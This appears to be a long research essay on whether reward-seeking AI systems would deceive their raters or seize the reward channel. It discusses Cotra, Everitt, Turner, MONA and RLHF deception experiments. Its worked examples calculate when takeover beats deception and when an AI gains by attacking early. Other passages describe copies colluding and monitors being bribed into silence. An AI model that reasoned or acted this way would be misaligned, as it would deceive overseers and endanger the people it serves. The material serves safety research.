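Some critics think that talk of satisfying AIs greatly understates the danger. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an AI's wants to a person's. A diver with enough oxygen stops wanting more, but may never stop wanting to improve the world. It argues that if even one of an AI's many wants has no limit, the AI will want everything.

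An AI might never finish pursuing even a modest goal, as with Cohen's agent and its fortress. The supplement gives the example of an AI that only wants a certain car to be red and never stops guarding it against blue paint. Carlsmith sees a similar danger in a reward-seeker that wants no one ever to edit its stored reward, even after the episode ends.

These examples are a serious objection to relying on satiation to control a superintelligence. An AI that was certain to win could take over to satisfy even a tiny remaining want. The objection is less serious for a weaker AI, which would have to risk nearly everything it wants for a small gain. Mallen agrees that satiation would eventually fail and recommends it only to keep AIs cooperative for longer, so that they can help solve the problem. But that help is largely safety research that people struggle to check, which is where an AI seeking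 ratings has the most opportunity to deceive them.

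## What the AI wants: a good opinion, a high rating or a stored number

Developers can satisfy an AI with few resources only if they know what it wants, and "high ratings" is too vague an answer. An honest repair of the payment page produces good results at every link of the reward channel, from the customers' payments to the weight update, so developers can't tell from it which link the AI has come to care about. Once the AI can lie, threaten people or edit files, it can get good results at some links but not others.

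### Five possible objects

An AI that wants customers to be able to pay benefits only indirectly from falsely telling the rater that they can, for instance if the rater is about to cancel a repair that the AI thinks is sound. Seizing control would stop people from cancelling the repair, so even this AI has some motive to resist them, unless it also wants people to make the final decision.

If the AI wants the rater's sincere good opinion, a convincing false report is as effective as good work, but a threat is useless. If it wants the rating, her good opinion is only one way to get it, and a threat or a stolen password would also work. If it wants the stored number, it can bypass her, though it has to worry about people who might correct the record.

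An influence-seeking AI might want weight updates that strengthen its own way of thinking, and in one of Christiano's variants, an AI wants a copy of itself in training to get a low loss. Fooling the rater helps such an AI only if developers train on her ratings. If they have stopped training the model, a high rating won't change its weights, and the AI would have to get control of the training computers to receive any update.

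| What the AI wants | What secures it | Is deception enough? | What seizure adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome in the world | Repairing the page | No, because a false report leaves the page broken | People can't undo the repair |
| The rater's sincere belief | Good work or a convincing false report | Yes, until she learns the truth | She can never learn the truth |
| The rating entered | Persuasion, a threat or a stolen login | Yes, while she types what she believes | The rating no longer depends on her opinion |
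| The number stored | A high rating or a direct edit | Yes, while the number follows the rating | Nobody can correct the number later |
| The weight update | A high number that the training program reads, or a change to the program | Only if developers train on the rating | The AI decides whether and how its weights change |

For the belief, the rating and the number, a lie can get the AI what it wants today, and seizure makes the result last.

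### Cotra's three readings of reward

Cotra acknowledges it isn't clear exactly what "maximizing reward" would mean after Alex's release. She considers three readings and argues that under each, Alex would eventually do best by taking control.

On the first reading, Alex cares about the number that a Magma datacenter records for the episode. It could seize the building by force, edit the data and fight off anyone who tried to enter a very negative number. This doesn't fit an AI that wants approval, because editing the data wouldn't change people's opinion of its work and the attack would lower it.

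The second reading is that Alex cares about certain people entering a positive number. Alex could then take them hostage, make them type high scores and hold off their rescuers. Cotra notes that the same reading covers people writing positive comments or looking happy in front of a camera. It fits an AI that wants the outward signs of approval, but again not one that wants approval itself, since the hostages would think terribly of Alex. Training could easily produce an AI that wants the signs, because they are all the training program receives.

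On the third reading, Alex wants people to believe, over the long run, that it is doing a good job. It could take control of everything they see of its work. If they asked to see bug reports or the program running on a cluster, it would show them impressive records of things that never happened. On this reading, an approval-seeker does have a reason to seize the reward channel, and it might not need violence until somebody tried to check whether the records were true.

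Even this reading fits only an AI that wants the rater's good opinion whether or not it deserves it. A rater who reads invented records approves of a repair that Alex never made. If Alex wanted her to think well of what it had really done, her praise would mean nothing to it, much as praise for a stolen poem means nothing to a plagiarist who wants people to admire his own writing. An AI that wanted deserved approval would have to let her see its failures. Ratings favour an AI that wants only her good opinion, because it gets higher ratings whenever a false report would impress her more than the truth.

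### Whether a coerced or drugged rater approves

A coerced rater doesn't approve of the work. But Cotra adds that, depending on how Alex interprets human belief, its copies might change people's minds directly. They could use drugs, brain surgery or cult methods, or genetically engineer more docile humans.

A drugged rater is harder to classify, because she isn't lying when she calls the work wonderful. If the drug makes her delighted with everything, she will praise a broken payment page as warmly as a working one, so her praise no longer involves any judgement of the page. Drugging her therefore satisfies an AI that wants her in a particular state of mind, but not one that wants her to judge its work favourably.

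The ratings can't establish whether the AI has learned to want any approval or only approval from someone in her right mind. If every rater in the laboratory was sober and free to disagree, both goals fit the ratings equally well, as Cohen's two hypotheses about reward fit the same camera readings. Pretraining might favour the stricter goal, since people generally don't count drugged consent as consent. But real raters are sometimes tired, hurried or flattered, and training rewards their approval just as fully, so an AI could learn that approval given with impaired judgement counts.

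It also matters whose approval the AI wants. Cotra's list of possible methods includes killing the less gullible humans. Suppose six raters give an AI 9 and four give it 2. Removing the four critics raises the average from 6.2 to 9 but lowers the total from 62 to 54. An AI that wants a high average therefore has a motive to kill the critics, while one that wants the highest total would do better to win them over. An AI that wants these ten people to think well of it can't get what it wants by replacing any of them.

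If a language model does the rating, its opinion and its rating are hard to tell apart. A string of nonsense that makes the model output a 10 is perhaps the nearest equivalent to a drug, and an AI that wants approval from such a rater might see nothing wrong with using the string.

### Changing the reward function or fooling it

Everitt and colleagues draw a related formal distinction between tampering with a reward function and tampering with its input. A reward function is a program that turns information about the world into a number. An agent tampers with the function if it rewrites the program, changes its output or corrupts the feedback that trains it. For instance, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that always gives it the maximum reward. An agent tampers with the input if it leaves the program alone but gives it false information.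 In their example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

If a rater's judgement serves directly as the reward function, lying to her is input tampering and drugging her is function tampering. If her ratings are instead used to train a reward model, lying to her is also function tampering, because it corrupts the feedback that shapes the reward function.

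Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Its reward is:

d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want d to be 1 and r to be −1, but the agent can flip either number by stepping on a tile. Suppose it can reach one diamond and two rocks. Delivering only the diamond earns 1, while flipping r to 1 and delivering everything earns 3. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the reward it will actually receive, so it steps on the tile.

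Now suppose that the agent judges every plan by the reward function it has at the moment of planning. It still counts each rock as −1, even in a future where r has become 1. Delivering everything is then worth 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than delivering the diamond alone, and the agent leaves the tile alone. The two agents, planning at time k, add up different things over the future times t:

ordinary agent: sum of R(S_t; Θ_t)

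current-function agent: sum of R(S_t; Θ_k)

Here S_t is the state of the world at time t, and Θ_t is the reward function in force then. Rewriting a later function can raise the first sum, but the later functions don't appear in the second.

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function loses one motive for seizing the reward channel, because it has no reason to rewrite the function itself. But it may still want to stop other people from rewriting it. Everitt and colleagues consider a grid where the function wrongly rewards gathering rocks until the agent meets the user, who corrects the function. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour walks around the user and goes on gathering rocks. A second agent also judges plans by its current function, but it ignores this effect and plans as if that function would govern all its future actions. It walks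 past the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

The results also depend on assumptions that might fail in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the reward function, the agent might change that function to convince them that it would cooperate.

Neither design protects the reward function's input. In another version of the grid, the agent and its reward function share a camera that covers four tiles, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on the lens. The function counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area, so four fakes score higher than one real diamond. An agent that judges plans by this function has a reason to keep it, because it gives the fakes their value.

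Covering the lens also stops the agent from seeing where it is going. If the agent and the reward function had separate cameras, the agent could fool the reward function without blinding itself. A language model that lies to its rater is usually in this second position. It reads the error log and the rater reads its report, so it loses no information by deceiving her.

Everitt and colleagues describe ways to remove the motive for input tampering. One is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs, because an agent that has stuck fake diamonds on the lens may still know where the real one is. This works only if the function interprets those beliefs correctly, which is a separate problem from Cohen's objection about the agent's model of the world.

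Their work on learned reward functions also suggests an answer to the drugged rater. An agent could pursue the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Drugging the rater would then be pointless, because the agent would still be pursuing what she would have wanted without the drug. The agent would have to predict what that is, which may take a lot of computation.

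These results assume that designers can choose how an agent evaluates its plans. Developers of language models mostly choose what to reward, and then have to find out what goals the model has learned.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner doubts that AIs will usually want reward. He defines a reward optimizer as an AI that reliably prefers getting reward to finishing the task when it can't have both. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot is mostly processing information about trash, so the training updates strengthen its tendency to notice trash and pick it up.

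Later the robot learns what the button does. Pressing it would mainly make the robot more likely to press it again, and a robot that cares about clearing trash has no reason to want that. It might even avoid the button, because it can foresee becoming a robot that leaves trash on the floor.

High reward in training doesn't show that an AI wants reward. If the goal in a training task is the only red object, selecting for reward favors AIs that go to the goal and AIs that go to red things just as strongly as AIs that want reward.

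This argument is strongest against the idea that a model would want the stored number, which it may never have noticed during training. It is weaker against the idea that a model would want the rater's good opinion, because a language model often does well by working out what a rater would like, and the updates would strengthen those thoughts. Turner conceded in 2025 that pretraining might also let a model think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and that RLHF might strengthen such thoughts.

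The robot could still want control of the button. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the argument, pointed out that the robot would probably want to stop people from using the button to change its values. It would then seize the reward channel even though it didn't care about reward. Cotra expects the same of an Alex with motives other than reward.

Cohen told Hear This Idea that the disagreement is partly about words. He sees no difference between an AI that believes its reward comes from winning at chess and one that just wants to win at chess. He would rather ask which observations an AI treats as evidence about its goal. A chatbot that cared only about hearing its user say "perfect, that's great" could still interfere with the microphone.

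Cohen also thinks it would take tremendous evidence to show that an AI could, without trying to, get far more reward than any person. His interviewer offered evolution as a counterexample, since people want much besides descendants. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and can work only with lives people have actually lived. It hasn't had time to adapt anyone to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate situations in which a substitute goal stops producing reward, and train the AI on those.

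The chatbot example shows that an AI can tamper with its feedback without wanting anything it would call "reward". The argument about trying proves less. An AI that gets very high reward must be trying for something closely tied to reward, but in training the rater's good opinion may be tied to reward almost as closely as the stored number is.

The dispute also depends on the training method. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's claim that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments. One critic argues that capable agents, like people, plan with a model of the world and so fall outside the limits Turner later set on his own claim.

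### What selection can tell apart

Mallen's behavioural selection model allows for both Turner's robot and Cohen's reward maximiser. It treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the AI does. "Pick up trash when you see it" could be one pattern, and "do whatever earns reward" another. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it.

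Mallen draws a simple causal diagram for a coding AI. The AI's actions affect how many tests its code passes and how the reward model scores it. These two results add up to the reward, which determines how much influence the patterns behind those actions have in the deployed model. That influence has long-run consequences in the world. To predict a motive's success, one places it on the diagram and asks whether an AI pursuing it would increase that motive's influence.

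In this model, an AI can do equally well whether it wants reward, wants influence, has a schemer's long-term goal or has a well-balanced patchwork of narrower motives. An AI that wants only to pass the correct tests does worse, because it could earn more reward by also passing faulty tests and scoring well with the reward model.

Suppose one copy of the stored number goes into a log and another goes to the training program. An AI that wants a high number in the log will do well as long as the easiest way to get it is to write good code, because that raises both copies. If it learns to edit only the log, the edit won't raise the training program's copy, so training would not specifically strengthen that behaviour. If it edits the copy that the training program reads, the next update will strengthen whatever led to the edit. Whether training favours wanting a high number in the log therefore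 depends on which files the AI can edit.

An AI that wants praise from developers can also do well under selection, because praise and reward usually rise together. Selection alone therefore does not rule out several of the objects in the table. Simplicity does not single out reward either, because several closely related motives are just as simple, as Mallen argued in January for Redwood Research.

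The model gives a reason to expect something broader than Turner's patchwork. When an AI meets a new kind of task, it may have no suitable habit but still know what would earn reward. Training then strengthens the general motive that led it to use this knowledge. *physics of rl toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* formalises this idea in a toy model, in which general patterns can outcompete narrower ones if what the AI learns in one environment carries over to others. An AI that reasons explicitly about reward might also find good strategies faster, even if it does badly at first.

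Mallen doesn't expect training to find the best-performing motives every time. An AI that gets caught using a trick early may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded, and pretraining may keep a model from trying some tricks at all. What such models learned about honesty and approval from human text may shape their motives more than the exact flaws in their ratings do.

### Reward as one candidate among several

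The *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, treats reward as one hypothesis about what the fictional system Agent-3 would want. Other hypotheses are that Agent-3 adopts its written instructions, the goals its developers intended, or a partly distorted version of these.

The supplement calls the reward hypothesis "Reward/reinforcement", which could cover both the stored number and the weight update. The difference would matter if a company kept scoring its AI but stopped training it. An AI that wanted the number would still have a reason to seek high scores, while one that wanted the update would not.

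In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, says that an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict that any single guess is unlikely to be right. That favours arguments that work for several possible goals over stories that depend on one. Cotra's argument works for several, since she reaches a takeover from each of her three readings. But in each reading, a takeover is worth the trouble only if Alex wants its number, its ratings or its good reputation to last long enough.

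## When seizing control pays better than deceiving

How long an AI would have to keep control for a seizure to be worthwhile depends on how much reward it gets by deceiving its raters, how secure that reward is and how likely the seizure is to succeed. Cotra expects an AI to attempt a seizure once doing so offers more expected reward than continuing to please humans, but she gives no numbers for either. The numbers below only illustrate the comparison and are not estimates for real systems.

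### A worked example

Suppose an AI cares about its total reward over its next 100 steps, where each step is a stretch of work that can earn up to 1 point. By doing passable work and deceiving its raters about the rest, it earns 0.9 per step. Seizing the reward channel takes three steps, and the AI earns nothing during them. If it succeeds, it gives itself 1 point for each of the remaining 97 steps. If it fails, people shut it down and it earns nothing more. Let p be its chance of success:

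deceiving: 100 × 0.9 = 90

seizing: 97 × p

Seizing control is better than deceiving only if p, the AI's probability of winning, is above 90/97, or about 0.93, so an AI that thinks its probability of winning is 0.9 should keep deceiving.

This assumes that the AI can count on its 0.9. In practice, somebody might discover the lies, or the company might replace the model. Suppose that under human control there is a 1% risk, between each step and the next, of losing all later reward. Deceiving is then worth:

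0.9 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹) ≈ 57.1

A successful seizure still yields 97, so the threshold falls to 0.59.

Cotra argued that people can't always give the maximum reward, but they might come close. If they give 0.99 per step and there is no risk, deceiving yields 99, which is more than the 97 from seizing control even when success is certain. With the 1% risk, deceiving yields 62.8, so seizing is better if its probability of success, p, is above 0.65.

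| Steps left | Pay per step | Risk per step | Deceiving yields | Seizing pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | None | 90 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.5% | 71.0 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1% | 57.1 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.99 | None | 99 | Never pays |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1% | 62.8 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1% | 4.4 | Never pays |

The risk of losing reward can therefore matter more than a low reward. When the risk is 1%, raising the reward from 0.9 to 0.99 per step lifts the threshold only from 0.59 to 0.65, and raising it to the maximum leaves the threshold at about 0.65. Halving the risk while keeping the reward at 0.9 lifts the threshold to 0.73. An AI that gets nearly all the reward it could want might still have good reason to take control if it doubts that the reward will continue. Developers who try to satisfy an AI with high ratings would also have to convince it that the ratings will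 last.

The example assumes that a successful seizure is perfectly secure. If rival AIs or a human counterattack left the AI with the same 1% risk afterwards, the threshold would go back up to about 0.94, because the AI's large gain from seizing control in the risky case comes from escaping that risk.

Insecurity also gives the AI a reason to attack earlier. Suppose its chance of success is 0.95 now and will be 0.99 in ten steps. If it faces no risk in the meantime, attacking now is worth 92.2 points and waiting is worth 95.1, so it should wait. With the 1% risk, waiting is worth only 86.5, so it should attack now. An insecure AI is therefore more likely to try too early and fail, which would at least warn people, while one that faces no risk can wait until it is almost certain to win.

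### An AI that wants only so much

The AI in the example is risk-neutral, so it values a 50% chance of 97 points as much as a certain 48.5. Suppose instead that it wants 50 points and has no use for more. If its reward is secure, it can get them by deceiving raters for 56 steps, and seizing control would only put them at risk. But with the 1% risk, it has just a 58% chance of lasting 56 steps, so it should seize control if p is above 0.58. That is almost the same threshold as for the risk-neutral AI.

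An AI that wanted only 10 points would have to last 12 steps, and its threshold would be about 0.90. Limited wants make an AI safer if it can satisfy them quickly or trust that its rewards will continue. They help much less if it has to wait a long time in a world it finds unpredictable.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that developers deliberately train AIs to have preferences of this kind about money and other resources. It recommends aiming for the utility function:

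u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, and α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. As wealth grows, u approaches 1 but never reaches it. If α is 0.01, u is already about 0.98 at $394, so owning the universe would be only slightly better.

Suppose this AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that humans have a 51% chance of honouring a promise to pay it x dollars. It should cooperate if:

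0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

A promise of about $394 is enough, or roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future money by 10% a year. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of winning would demand more than half the universe, even if it trusted the promise completely. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the price would be about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks could still be a bargain for a superintelligent worker.

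The size of the prize hardly matters to such an AI, and its decision depends on whether it thinks payment is more likely than victory. Like satiation, the deal fails once the AI is nearly certain it would win, so Forethought recommends it for earlier, weaker AIs. Developers could also make an AI too risk-averse, and it might then steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of accepting a 51% chance of $394.

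Training might produce a similar limit by accident. Some algorithms restrict how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20%. Past that point, extra reward doesn't strengthen the action. Redwood Research suggests this could produce an AI that cares about reward only up to a certain amount, though it could also favour an AI that seeks influence directly.

### How long an episode lasts

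The worked example gives very different results for 100 steps and for 5. With 5 steps left, seizing control yields at most 2 points, so it never beats deceiving. If the AI can securely get 0.9 points per step by deceiving, it would need more than 30 steps to gain from seizing control, even if it were certain to succeed. For an AI that wants reward only on the current episode, the choice therefore depends heavily on how long it believes the episode will last.

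An episode needn't match a single conversation or job. Suppose an AI repairs a payment page, and developers then ask it to check the repair for mistakes. If training rewards the review separately, the review is a different episode, and an AI that cares only about the current episode has no reason to protect the repair's rating. Training could also give one reward for work across many conversations, making them a single long episode.

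An AI that treats its entire deployment as one episode might have time to overpower humanity before it gets its reward, while an AI rewarded after building one training environment is unlikely to. Companies could therefore give AIs smaller jobs. In an example from Redwood Research, instead of telling AIs to advance the frontier of AI, companies would assign them many limited tasks, such as making one part of training more efficient on a small budget. The AIs would coordinate less well, much as bureaucracy makes a large organisation less efficient. Mallen thinks companies might accept this inefficiency if they saw enough serious misbehaviour from AIs with ambitious tasks.

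An AI could also care about something narrower than the episode. Basic reinforcement learning strengthens each action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Unlike the risk in the worked example, discounting also reduces the value of reward under the AI's own control. With a 1% discount and no risk, the seizure threshold is about 0.94.

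An AI that cares only about the return on its current action can still be far-sighted, because the return includes later rewards. If a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models, and the discount factor γ is 1, every action in the episode has the same return. The AI then behaves like one that cares about the whole episode.

The two kinds of AI behave differently when training scores actions separately. Suppose the edits to the payment page get one score and the final report gets another, and each score is used to train only the work it measures. While writing the report, an AI that cares about its current action would admit that the edits were poor if doing so raised the report's score. An AI that cares about the whole episode would also consider how the admission would affect the score for the edits.

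This narrow kind of selfishness makes a takeover harder, because almost any takeover requires many actions. The AI would have to rely on its later actions to complete the plan and then reward the earlier ones.

### Reward beyond the episode

An AI might instead look beyond the episode. It could want high rewards on future tasks, or it could want people never to lower the reward for its present task. Training gives it little direct reason to care about future tasks because, as one critic of Cotra's story points out, it gets no reward for an action that helps only in other episodes. But the late corrections that Cotra thought might make Alex far-sighted do give an AI a reason to care about the reward for its present task.

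Allowing rewards to be revised late can also undo the protection of a short episode. In the case with 5 steps left, suppose an AI that seized control could give itself full marks for all five steps, including the three it spent on the seizure. Seizing would then yield 5p instead of 2p, which would exceed the 4.5 points from secure deception if p were above 0.9. A company could prevent this by making rewards final on a fixed date, but then it could not penalise fraud it discovered later.

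A future winner might also reward the AIs that had helped it, as in Mallen's account of bribes that work without any communication. Redwood Research mentions a stranger possibility, raised by Carlsmith, in which an AI that cares only about the present suspects it might be in a simulation created by a future AI that has already won and is rewarding help with takeovers.

Developers can make some of these distant rewards harder to deliver. Mallen suggests that when one AI monitors another for misbehaviour, the developers could avoid storing the monitor's outputs, so that a later winner couldn't go back and reward them. The developers would lose little, because they could run the monitor again on the same input if they needed to correct a mistake. However, a determined winner might find another way to deliver the reward, though it would take more resources.

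### Training one step at a time

Developers might be able to keep an AI from learning long plans in the first place. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high reward later. MONA strengthens an action only if it earns reward immediately or an overseer thinks it will be useful later. The quantity to maximise at each step is:

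r_MONA = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer can look far ahead when giving approval, so the AI can still learn to carry out long tasks. But it learns only plans whose individual steps make sense to the overseer. The actual results of those steps don't affect the approval.

The researchers tested this in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block falling in. The designers want the agent to push in one block, but the agent can obstruct the camera's view and then push in two. Ordinary training teaches it to do this, because the later points reinforce the earlier move of obstructing the camera. With MONA, obstructing the camera earns no points and no approval, so the agent pushes in a single block.

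Like the move in front of the camera, the three unrewarded steps in the worked example reduce immediate reward and make sense only because of what comes afterwards. If an overseer didn't approve of them, MONA would give an AI no incentive to take even the first.

A second experiment used a language model to assess invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten version. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA didn't do this.

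The model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries when the researchers changed how they calculated approval. They had a frozen model make the loan decision from each summary and used the result as approval for the summary, so hiding nationality could again earn more reward. Approval therefore has to be based on whether an action looks useful beforehand, not on what happens next. This conflicts with Magma's practice of correcting rewards as the results of Alex's work become clear. Late corrections catch more fraud, but they also reward plans that nobody understood at the start.

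MONA does little to prevent rater manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simple causal model, that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to control its present approval, for instance by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. If MONA worked perfectly, it would remove the incentive to carry out a long-term plan to seize the reward channel, but the agent would still have an incentive to deceive the rater about its current action.

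The method would also fail if a single step were powerful enough to cause a disaster. Developers have to choose steps small enough for people to evaluate, and it is unclear how small those would need to be for a strongly superhuman AI. The method removes one incentive for an AI to pursue long-term goals, but such goals might still come from pretraining or from the character that developers try to give the model.

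Another drawback is that the AI can't learn good strategies that its overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Developers could let the AI optimise over several steps instead of one, but in Camera Dropbox a longer horizon improved performance and also made reward hacking more likely. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

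Good approval may be hard to provide. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) compares ideal approval with approval from a trained model. In the original researchers' data, an agent with ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases, while an agent trained with ideal approval never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. In Heath's best run with learned approval, the agent also never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

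Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may have needed more training. We can also learn little from an agent that can barely push a block into a hole about whether learned approval would stop a capable one from cheating.

Redwood Research suggests that developers could also train an AI with MONA, then set the approval to zero during deployment so that every action depended on the same final reward. The training favours an AI that cares about its current action over one that cares about the whole episode, though it could produce some other mixture of motives. The AI would work as well as an ordinary reward-seeker, but when choosing each action it would still care only about that action's reward. To take over, it would have to cooperate across many actions with no common goal beyond the final reward.

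### Whether copies would help one another

Copies of an AI that each want their own reward also face a free-rider problem. Together they might be able to seize the reward channel, but each copy would rather leave the dangerous work to the others.

Suppose each copy expects a reward of 0.9 under human control and would get 1 after a takeover. A copy that helps has a 5% risk of being caught and losing everything. Its help raises the plot's chance of success from 69% to 70%. If the winners pay every copy, the choices are worth:

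holding back: 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.1 = 0.969

helping: 0.95 × (0.9 + 0.70 × 0.1) ≈ 0.922

Each copy does better by holding back, but if they all hold back, there is no takeover. The winners could solve this by rewarding only the copies that helped. Holding back would then be worth 0.9, and helping would be the better choice for a copy that trusted the winners to do so.

That trust raises a problem known as Parfit's hitchhiker, after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver for a lift into town. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying, and a driver who can foresee this will leave him in the desert. The copies that help are in the driver's position, because they take risks before the winners give them anything in return. In the numerical example, a copy should help only if it thinks the winners are at least 68% likely to keep their promise.

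In theory, reinforcement learning favours AIs that wouldn't reward past help, since doing so brings them no further benefit. But the hitchhiker in Parfit's thought experiment has to give up money he wants to keep, whereas the winning AIs would lose almost nothing by giving high ratings. Redwood Research therefore suggests that a slight concern for the other copies, or a habit of keeping promises that require very little sacrifice, might be enough to make them give those ratings.

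The winners would need few resources to repay the copies, so they could reward each one according to how much it helped, which also reduces the free-rider problem. But they might misjudge how much each copy helped, and rewarding every copy would take only slightly more resources. A copy that expected them to do this would again have reason to hold back. Mallen thinks the arguments against cooperation are too fragile to offer much reassurance, and that seems right. Purely selfish copies would have trouble organising a takeover, but copies that were even slightly less selfish could overcome it.

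Copies may not be purely selfish. Forethought considers a range, from copies that care as much about one another's payments as about their own to copies that care only about their own. If they care equally, one payment could satisfy them all, but they would also find it easier to act together. Forethought recommends paying each copy, which works whether or not they care about one another's payments. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, some agents gave up their own runs, which is hard to explain if each wanted only its own reward.

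A reward-seeker would expose plotters for a better rating, so developers can use one copy to monitor another. This stops working when attacks become so subtle that people can't confirm them. The monitor may then expect no reward for an accurate report, while the plotters can promise it a reward for staying silent.

One suggestion is for developers to investigate a few reports very thoroughly, perhaps spending $10 million on each of 20 cases, and keep a small chance of doing the same for any later report. This could make honesty worthwhile for the monitor even if people usually couldn't check its reports. But developers would have to convince the monitor that they would spend the money, and some attacks might be too subtle to confirm however much they spend. The monitor also may not calculate its expected reward at all, so investigations may matter less than what it has learned to do in easier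 cases.

### Whether gradual change favours compromise

An AI could also bargain openly with people instead of deceiving or overpowering them. One critic of takeover arguments thinks this would usually be the better choice if AI progress is gradual. There may be a long period after AIs stop being helpless and before any one of them could defeat everybody else. During that period, fighting would be risky and trade profitable, so an AI that could earn what it wants would have little reason to start a war.

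The critic adds that growing power needn't make AIs more violent. If AIs become far more productive than humans, they can get rich by selling their work, and humans will pose less of a threat to them. AIs will also want laws that protect them from one another. If they stole everything from humans, each AI would have to worry that it might be next, especially once newer models had made it obsolete. Societies don't usually confiscate the wealth of everyone over 80, partly because younger people expect to grow old.

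Defenders of the takeover argument reply that an AI could obey the law while it was weak and use the time to gain trust and power. Peaceful behaviour during the gradual period would then be weak evidence of what it would do later. AIs could also make a bargain that left humans out. If they could take over together, they might keep laws that protected one another and divide everything else among themselves.

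By then, human work might be worth less to AIs than the raw materials in human cities. The critic answers that people could live on investments and pensions, as many retired people do, and that AIs which value a stable legal system would have reason to respect those claims. They would have much less reason if they could take human property without weakening their own rights.

The argument also applies better to an AI that wants wealth than to one that wants high ratings. A company can change or delete a model's stored reward without breaking any property law, so the AI would need some other assurance that its ratings were safe. Competition could also leave the AI with less to lose, because developers can train another one to do the same job more cheaply.

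Gradual change still gives people time to provide that assurance. They could build a record of keeping promises to AIs, which would lower the risk that an AI sees in staying under human control. But the AI's chance of winning a conflict would probably rise during the same period. In the worked example, eliminating a 1% risk raises the threshold for seizing control from a 0.59 chance of success to 0.93, so an AI with a 0.95 chance would still do better by seizing control. People would then also have to raise its reward to at least about 0.92 per step, and keep both promises as it grew stronger.

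## Experiments on deceiving raters and tampering with reward

The worked example assumes an AI that compares deception with seizure and chooses whichever yields more reward. Experiments can show whether trained models deceive their raters and whether they tamper with their rewards. Cotra's story also requires that a model that has learned to deceive goes on to attack later links in the reward channel without anyone directing it to.

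### Learning to convince raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared small language models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Human raters had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

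After training, raters approved of more of the models' work, but the work was hardly ever better. The last column below covers problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% |
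| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs, with reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Training made the models' wrong answers more convincing. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented more believable evidence, such as statistics. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, so raters relied on a few quick tests of their own, which the programs passed. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

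Nobody told these models to mislead anyone. The researchers chose the reward for programs after watching how raters worked, and it agreed with the raters' judgements almost as well as the raters agreed with one another. It does seem to invite misleading programs, because a program can pass two simple tests and fail every harder one. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models got more right and misled people far less often, which suggests that the faulty reward caused the misleading behaviour.

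The models could influence only what the raters believed and had no access to any later step in the reward channel, so the study can't show whether deception leads to seizure. It also gives no reason to think the models knew they had raters, since trial and error could have produced the same arguments. Wen and colleagues add that they tested only two kinds of task, asked raters only for a verdict of right or wrong, and didn't compare raters of different ability. More expert raters with more time might have done much better.

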